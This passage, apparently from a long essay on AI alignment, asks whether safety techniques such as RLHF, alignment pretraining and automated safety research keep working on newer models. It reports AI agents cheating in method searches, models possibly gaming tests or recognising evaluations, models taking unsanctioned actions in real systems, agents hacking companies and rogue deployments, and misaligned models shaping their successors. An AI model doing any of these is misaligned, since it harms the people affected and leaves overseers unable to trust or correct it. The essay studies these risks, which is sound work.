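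Otherwise the cell has to stay empty. Without the 45% in the invented table, a reader would still know that the new technique does better than the old one on the old test, and that the new technique fails more often on the new test than on the old test. But they couldn't tell whether the old technique would have failed the new test 45% of the time or 10%. If it were 10%, the new technique would be worse than the old one against the threat people now worry about.

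## Testing an unchanged technique on a newer model

A fixed-technique test runs the old technique, with its specification unchanged, on a newer or larger model. Researchers can use it to fill an empty cell in a crossed comparison. It is the most direct check of a claim that a technique has survived, but most studies that come close to it changed something besides the model.

### The design of the test

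Suppose a technique cut an old model's failure rate from 50% to 10%. Years later, researchers apply it to a new model and cut its failure rate from 12% to 9%. The two models end up with similar failure rates, but the technique removed 80% of the old model's failures and only 25% of the new one's. The new model's low failure rate is mostly due to whatever made it fail less often without the technique.

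The test therefore needs an untreated copy of the new model, along with a few other precautions:

1. Repeat the technique on the old model and check that the original result comes back. If it doesn't, the specification is probably missing something.
2. Take the new model at the matching stage of its training. InstructGPT's recipe starts from a model that has only learned to continue text, so applying it to a finished assistant would test something else.
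3. Train one copy with the technique and leave another alone. A third copy can get a dummy version, such as random rewards, to show whether any training at all would have helped.
4. Score every copy with both the old measure and the current one.
5. Before looking at any results, write down what may be retuned and what would count as failure.

*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a replication study from outside alignment, first repeats an earlier experiment with the same prompt, data and method, then tries other kinds of model. The earlier experiment used three versions of GPT that OpenAI had scheduled for shutdown in 2026. Once a model is shut down, outsiders can no longer repeat an experiment on it.

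Red-teaming needs a different control, because finding fewer failures could mean either a safer model or less effective testing. One solution is to train a few known faults into a copy of the new model and count how many the testers find when given the same instructions, time and pay as in 2022.

### How much retuning to allow

New models often need different settings, such as a lower learning rate. If a test allows no adjustments, a good technique could fail just because its old settings don't suit the new model.

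With enough retuning, though, a technique can succeed by luck alone. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for safety training methods and caught 39 attempts at cheating. In 26 of them, an agent re-ran the same method hoping for a better score. Someone who tries forty learning rates and reports the best result exploits the same random variation in scores, usually without meaning to.

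In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues followed a reasonable rule when they moved two methods to new kinds of data. They could tune hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, but could not add or remove components.

The rule doesn't cover every case, because some settings can affect the technique as much as a component does. The weight of the drift penalty, β, is a hyperparameter, but a different value can change which answers training favours. It helps to keep the procedure for choosing a setting fixed and let the value vary. If the original team picked β by trying five values and asking people to compare the results, repeating this on the new model is part of the technique, but trying fifty values isn't.

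Training data raises the same question. In Chen and colleagues' study, 74% of the proposed methods trained a model partly on its own answers. Reusing the old model's answers would keep the text the same, but the new model would no longer be training on its own answers. For these methods, it makes more sense to keep the procedure the same and have the new model generate its own answers.

The clearest report would give two results, one with the original settings and one after the permitted retuning. If only the retuned version works, the technique has survived but needed retuning. If the technique works only after a new component is added, the version that works is a successor.

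### A formula for how far RLHF can go

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when optimising against a reward model starts to make answers worse and how this changes with the size of the models. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same effect with summaries.

Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a policy against each one, and checked the results with the large model's "gold" score.

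They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one, the gold score R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here β is a fitted number, unrelated to the weight of the drift penalty. Roughly, α describes how much real quality improves as the policy moves away from its starting point, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Real quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, the smaller reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

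For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at R = 1 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves to d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and R rises to 1.25.

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then held up to n = 60,000, which is the kind of test few claims about alignment techniques have passed.

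There is much less evidence about larger policies, because Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both peaked at almost the same distance and exploited the reward model about equally, so the technique didn't become more dangerous over this fivefold increase in size. It did improve the larger policy less, because that policy started out better.

The set-up also differs from ordinary RLHF. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no drift penalty, because in this experiment the penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. Because a model replaced the human judges, the study couldn't capture answers that fool people. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

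Later work has partly confirmed the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed judge, a language model that writes its verdicts. When the judge reasoned before answering, the largest policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The two smallest were still near their best when the recorded period ended. This may not contradict the 2022 result. Gao and colleagues compared policies by distance from the starting point, while the newer study compared them by training steps, and a large policy may move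 further per step. Either way, a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps may find that a larger policy starts to decline sooner.

### Ten failures and models up to 4.7 times larger

Chen and colleagues came closer to fully testing an unchanged technique. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing methods and trying them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

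They scored a method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark:

share of gap closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve one of them gets zero. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

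The team then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and compared each trained model with an untrained copy. The methods still helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The trained models also did better than the untrained copies in nearly all the automated audits, which used new scenarios.

This is good evidence because each agent had to write a full description of its method before training, the software locked that description so that nobody could change it afterwards, and a monitor checked that the code matched it. The audits are more convincing than the unseen benchmark, because the team had used the benchmark to choose which method to report.

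The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When one group of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

Side effects are less certain. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but it used so few test questions that a method could still pass with a drop of less than about 11 points. Scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten reported methods.

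For a human baseline, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. This comparison is also about who finds better methods, whereas the untrained copies show whether a method still works on a larger model.

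In a more dramatic result from the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for people who hope to keep inventing fixes. But Sonnet 5 found its method by trying more than 50 solutions on Opus 4.8 itself, so the result doesn't test whether an existing technique carries over to a newer model.

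### A method that stopped helping on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues moved a finished method to a commercial model. Their agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents' best method reached 0.97.

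The transferred method had scored 0.78 with small Qwen models. Before any training, it prompts the strong model to pick the better of two answers, using several wordings and both answer orders. It uses the strength of the model's preferences to estimate which of the weak teacher's labels are probably wrong, then corrects those labels and trains on the resulting set.

On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, the best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The team traced the problem to the first step, where the model's leanings on the new data were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model to choose A or B immediately, and suspect that letting it reason first might help. By their own rule for other data sets, adding that step would probably count as a new component. It would still serve the same function, so whether the technique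 had survived would again depend on which criterion people had chosen beforehand.

The failure is informative because it has a plausible cause, which is that the method relied on something the small models supplied and its steps achieved little without it. Wen and colleagues also expect that some methods that fail on small models will work on more capable ones.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

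In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn how to behave partly from text about AI in their training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a temptation and behaves well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

Each test question had one aligned and one misaligned option. The model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time when trained without the extra documents and 9% of the time when trained with them. On questions that were not used to produce the documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Adding the documents only near the end of the initial training gave most of the benefit.

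In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the idea on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. Midtraining comes between a model's main initial training and its post-training. One copy of the model was midtrained on documents about well-behaved AI, a second on documents about misbehaving AI, and a third had no midtraining. All three then had the same post-training.

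OpenAI used the original documents but changed several other parts of the specification:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | New models with 6.9 billion parameters | A model the size of o4-mini |
| **Amount of text** | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in the late versions | About 340 million tokens |
| **Mixed with other text** | Yes | No |
| **Post-training** | Imitation and DPO, with some safety examples | Imitation and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, without safety training |
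| **Alignment tests** | Mainly multiple-choice questions | The same questions, plus chats and tasks in which the model acts on its own |

On the original questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than among Tice and colleagues' models, and all three scored much higher. In chats, the copies trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The choice of set made little difference on most tests, though on one the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better. On tasks where the model acted on its own, the three copies' average scores were not significantly different.

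The copy trained on bad examples was a valuable control. Without it, OpenAI could have attributed the improvement in chats to stories about good behaviour. But stories about bad behaviour helped about as much, so the benefit may have come from training on any text about alignment.

The technique had some effect on the new model by the old measure, but the effect did not extend to harder tests. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to attempt those tests, so the crossed comparison will always lack their results. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the technique worked on the old model and failed on the new one. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, so the lower dose could explain part of the result.

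### Older methods on other models

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI method on Llama 3-8B. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%, and a helpfulness score fell by 9.8%. The model also sometimes got stuck repeating a cheerful goodbye. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the training data and thinks a larger model would have avoided it, as the original model, with about 52 billion parameters, apparently did.

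That explanation is plausible but untested. Zhang also replaced the original reinforcement learning with DPO and used GPT-4o as the judge, and any of these changes could have contributed. The result supports the general idea of training on AI feedback guided by written principles, but it can't show that the 2022 procedure works unchanged.

*Steering off Course* (2025) found that three methods that steer a model by using or changing its internal calculations were "extremely brittle" across models and tasks. Even models with only minor differences could respond very differently. A method with one good result on one model may therefore never have worked reliably enough to carry over to a newer one.

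Results on model size are also mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which safety training was least effective at removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular cue sets off) from the largest models tested. Larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but attacks improved faster with scale than this defence did. The trend for one technique therefore doesn't reliably predict the trend for another.

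### What these tests leave out

Testing a technique on models of different sizes doesn't show whether it works on a newer generation. A model from 2026 differs from one from 2022 in its data, its training stages and the work people give it, as well as its size. Gao and colleagues' two policies both came from the GPT-3 series and learned from similar text, so comparing them doesn't test those other differences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related gap: they didn't check whether their improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. In OpenAI's experiment, on the tests furthest from the documents, additional reinforcement learning mattered more than which documents the model had read.

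The newer model's training data may also include material about the tests, since Tice and colleagues, for example, published their questions and documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI safety might also make a model better at recognising a test, which would improve its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

The untreated copy used as a control may also show some effects of earlier alignment training. Before applying Constitutional AI, Zhang used answers written by GPT-4, which had been through RLHF, to teach the model to hold a conversation. Web text probably has the same effect, more weakly, because so much of it now comes from trained assistants. If the control already shows some of the old technique's results, the technique will seem to add less than it once did.

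Finally, the people best placed to run these tests have little reason to. Usually only the developer has a leading model in its untreated form, and its staff would rather spend their time on methods they might use. OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' idea while it was new and might be adopted. None of the studies described here runs InstructGPT's full 2022 recipe on a leading model of 2026, although the reinforcement learning would cost little compared with the model's initial training. The larger obstacles would be hiring people to write and rank answers, and persuading a company to spend money on a method it has already replaced.

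## Using the verdict as evidence about future systems

Running InstructGPT's full recipe on a leading model of 2026 would show only how well the recipe works in 2026, but people who cite a technique's history usually want to know about models that don't exist yet. A long lineage can support the claim that one technique will keep working unchanged on those models, or the claim that developers will keep repairing their techniques in time. The histories of RLHF and red-teaming fit the second claim better, because practitioners changed the steps of both as the systems changed.

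### What repair depends on

A technique that keeps working unchanged protects people even when nobody is checking it, but repairing a technique after it fails protects them only if developers notice the failure, can recover from the damage, and have time to fix the fault before it causes worse harm.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models fairly well aligned but worries about later ones. A commenter on the post argued that alignment is easier than people expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". When a bridge falls, engineers build the next one differently, and the commenter thinks AI developers will keep getting such chances because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage.

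Hubinger replied that a misaligned model can do lasting damage without taking over the world, because developers will very likely use it to design its successor. If it aligns that successor with its own goals, the more capable model will be misaligned too, and developers may never see an obvious failure they could learn from.

Incidents in 2026 suggest that even noticing a failure is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the cases, from January, which it found in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as severe. Anthropic also overlooked an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026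 Risk Report* (2026).

Failures are even harder to notice when models recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the newer models behaved better because they recognised the test, the apparent repair may only have made the fault harder to see.

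Developers can notice a fault and still not fix it in time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes that summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which Anthropic had described in earlier system cards. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May and hacking other companies in July, and the company disclosed this only at the end of July.

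But both companies could still respond. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that they reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. The incidents therefore fit the bridge analogy so far, with late inspections and slow repairs.

### An illustration with Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, turns a record of successes into a probability for the next trial. It is used here only as an illustration, because alignment techniques don't meet its assumptions. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the rule gives

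P(next trial succeeds) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start. The chance of four successes in a row is p<sup>4</sup>, which averages 1/5 over all those values. The chance of five in a row is p<sup>5</sup>, which averages 1/6. After four successes, the probability of a fifth is therefore (1/6) / (1/5), or 5/6.

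Suppose a lineage of techniques has lasted through four generations of models. The rule gives these answers for the fifth:

| Statement about the fifth generation | Record | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **The same technique, unchanged, will work** | Four successes in four trials | 5/6 |
| **A version rewritten for this generation will work** | No trials of that version | 1/2 |
| **Developers will repair the technique in time** | Four successes in four trials | 5/6 |

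The top and bottom rows have the same number but are predictions of different things. If developers rewrote the technique every time, they can use only the bottom row's 5/6, and that prediction would still hold if the new version failed at first and did some harm before anyone fixed it. A company would therefore be wrong to quote that 5/6 as the chance that its current training will work on its next model. The 1/2 in the middle row is just what the rule gives without data, and a few tests of the new version could raise or lower it.

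The 5/6 probability also covers only the next generation, and the chance of lasting through several is lower. After *n* successes and no failures, the chance that the next *k* trials all succeed is (n + 1) / (n + k + 1). After four successes, a technique has a 5/10 chance of lasting through five more generations.

### Why the rule's assumptions fail

With only four trials, the estimate depends largely on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 5/6, or 83%. A more pessimistic person who adds a second imaginary failure gets 5/7, or 71%. After a thousand successes, the two estimates would differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

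The rule also requires independent trials, which these are not. Successive models from one company share training data, staff and tests, so a single mistake in how the staff measure alignment can produce four apparent successes. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. If the four generations are only as informative as one independent trial, the rule gives 2/3.

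The most serious problem is that the next model may differ in kind, so the chance of success estimated from earlier models no longer applies. Exhaustive search works every time on small networks but is useless on large ones, and no one could predict this from the number of early successes. For alignment, the change might come when people can no longer judge a model's work, or when a model can first hide what it is doing.

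Developers use past models as evidence about new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. The company combines this with three other lines of evidence, including its alignment assessment of the new models. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

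### Arguments about carrying over to new capabilities

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, expects future capability advances to resemble past ones and not to break existing techniques completely. In online debates that began in 2023, Pope argued that RLHF makes chatbots follow instructions, stay on topic and invent fewer facts, objecting to the view that it merely stops them from saying rude things. Pope considers RLHF almost as general as reinforcement learning itself, except on tasks for which nobody can build a preference model.

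In response, a critic imagined developers training a chatbot not to offend users and then adding data that lets it design proteins. The critic asked whether the same techniques would keep it from accidentally killing patients.

Pope's answer depended on what "the same techniques" means. Pope thought that running RLHF again on the protein designs would obviously shape them. It was less certain whether the original chat training would also affect them. If the model planned in ordinary language, and its plans accurately described its proteins, training on language would constrain the proteins too, but it might not if words and proteins were poorly connected inside the model.

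The blackmail tests on Claude 4 give each side some support. Training on chats failed to carry over to tool use, as the critic feared. But a modest change to the training data helped, which is closer to Pope's view that developers can extend the method to the new situation. This evidence for repair comes from a case in which people could easily tell that blackmail was wrong.

Running RLHF again on proteins would need a judge who can tell a good design from a deadly one. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divided RLHF's problems into those that better versions of the method could solve and those that call for a different approach. The second group includes people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks well and the ways answers can mislead the people judging them. They also warned that a policy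 can behave badly in new situations even if every reward in its training was correct.

This kind of argument doesn't depend on the length of RLHF's record, because it identifies a condition under which the method should stop working. Developers have since changed some of the parts of RLHF that the argument concerns. Checkable rewards avoid relying on an unreliable human judge, but they only work on tasks with a checkable answer and don't solve the problem of new situations. AI judges may help people evaluate harder work, but someone has to establish that the AI judge is right.

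Other critics think Pope and his opponents mean different things by an advance in capabilities. Pope partly had in mind changes to how people build models, such as a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network during training. Changing the optimiser probably has little effect on a model's values. The critics are more worried about what a model can do, and suggest that several powerful new abilities might arrive at nearly the same time, making a model much more capable but no better aligned.

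Nate Soares calls such a change the "sharp left turn". He argues that alignment then generalises less well than capability, and that many of a system's existing alignment properties probably break. Because he predicts a break in the pattern, the smooth progress of earlier models can't settle whether he is right, and his prediction is hard to test before the break comes. Smooth progress is still some evidence against anyone who expected the break by now.

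A stricter position is that past experience can show that alignment doesn't transfer to the next model but can never show that it does, because even a long run of successes leaves the next case open. This is logically correct, but it applies equally to bridges, which people reasonably trust because engineers know why they stand and can test them with more weight than they will carry. Alignment researchers usually don't know why their methods work, and they can't test them on a model much more capable than any that exists.

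Researchers could get closer by testing methods on past systems. For example, they could spend a year or more developing methods on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and then check whether those methods would have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A success would be much more impressive than the transfers to models up to 4.7 times larger described earlier. A clear failure after several years of work would be a strong reason not to expect today's methods to last through a similar jump.

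The commenter who used the bridge analogy hopes to avoid big jumps through a chain in which each aligned model helps align the next, slightly smarter one. Hubinger agrees that this is the main plan and might work, but argues that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. Another commenter replies that whether the gap widens depends on the unit. If models can handle tasks of one, two, four and then eight hours, the gaps in hours are one, two and four, but each step is a single doubling. Neither unit measures how hard it is for one model to supervise the next, which is what the plan depends on. Hubinger adds that Anthropic still relies extensively on direct human oversight to catch alignment problems.

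Even if good behaviour carries over, the remaining failures could be enough for a disaster. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) puts about 90% on current AIs behaving roughly as intended on the vast majority of inputs, and about 80% on this lasting to early superintelligence if it is true now, which gives about 72% for both. He currently believes that even if both are true, misalignment would carry more than a 10% existential risk, because of the small minority of inputs on which the models go wrong.

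Christiano's view carries particular weight because he helped invent RLHF and had long expected AI to develop gradually and be made safe, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) attributes to Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton the view that RLHF is a "temporary band-aid" because it rewards a model for high scores rather than for actually helping people.

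According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what people wanted, to keep helping for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He also doubts that companies and governments would notice trouble early enough to respond.

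These probabilities are one expert's judgement, and nobody has a method for checking them, but they show that someone can accept that repair has worked so far and still expect it to fail soon. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and a similar delay would use up more than half of that year.

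### Failed techniques drop out of memory

People mostly debate the futures of techniques that have lasted, which makes lasting look more common than it is. Imagine 64 techniques, each with a 1/2 chance of surviving each new generation of models. After four generations, about four are left. Because each of these has survived all four generations, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 5/6 chance of surviving the fifth, but its real chance is still 1/2.

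This error doesn't show in the survivors' own records, only in a count of all 64 techniques. On average, the 64 go through 120 trials in total and survive 60, so the rule gives 61/122, or 1/2, which is correct.

Real techniques don't all have the same chance of lasting, and lasting is some evidence of quality. But lists of techniques do leave out failures. Few people listing promising defences today would think to include the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. A shared name hides more failures, because when developers replace a version of RLHF that didn't work, the new version keeps the name and the failed one rarely gets its own entry.

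People can also remember failures more readily than successes, because a break-in at a company makes the news and a safeguard that works for years does not. A fairer count would start with a list of methods from an early date, such as every method in the main alignment papers of 2018, and track each one whether or not anyone still uses it.

### Models that couldn't have done the harm

A technique can also get credit for preventing something that the model was unable to do. A year without a disaster is strong evidence that the technique worked only if an unsafe model would probably have been able to cause one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that training made a model safe, and that an unsafe model will cause a disaster whenever it can. Then a year passes without one. If an unsafe model would have had only a 10% chance of being able to cause a disaster that year, the probability that training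 worked rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 53%. If that chance was 90%, the probability that training worked rises to 91%.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agrees, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributes this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or the alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

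Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their finding means that the absence of a catastrophe tells us little about how large the training's effect was, not that the training had no effect.

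A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had similarly cited "the limited capabilities of Opus 4", along with experience with earlier models. Two favourable reviews in a row are weaker evidence for Anthropic's alignment methods than they may seem, because both relied partly on limits in the models' capabilities that Anthropic is working to overcome.

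There are signs that this protection is weakening. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI companies' internal agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. As models become able to do more damage, a year without any will be stronger evidence about their training, but a failure of that training will also do more harm.
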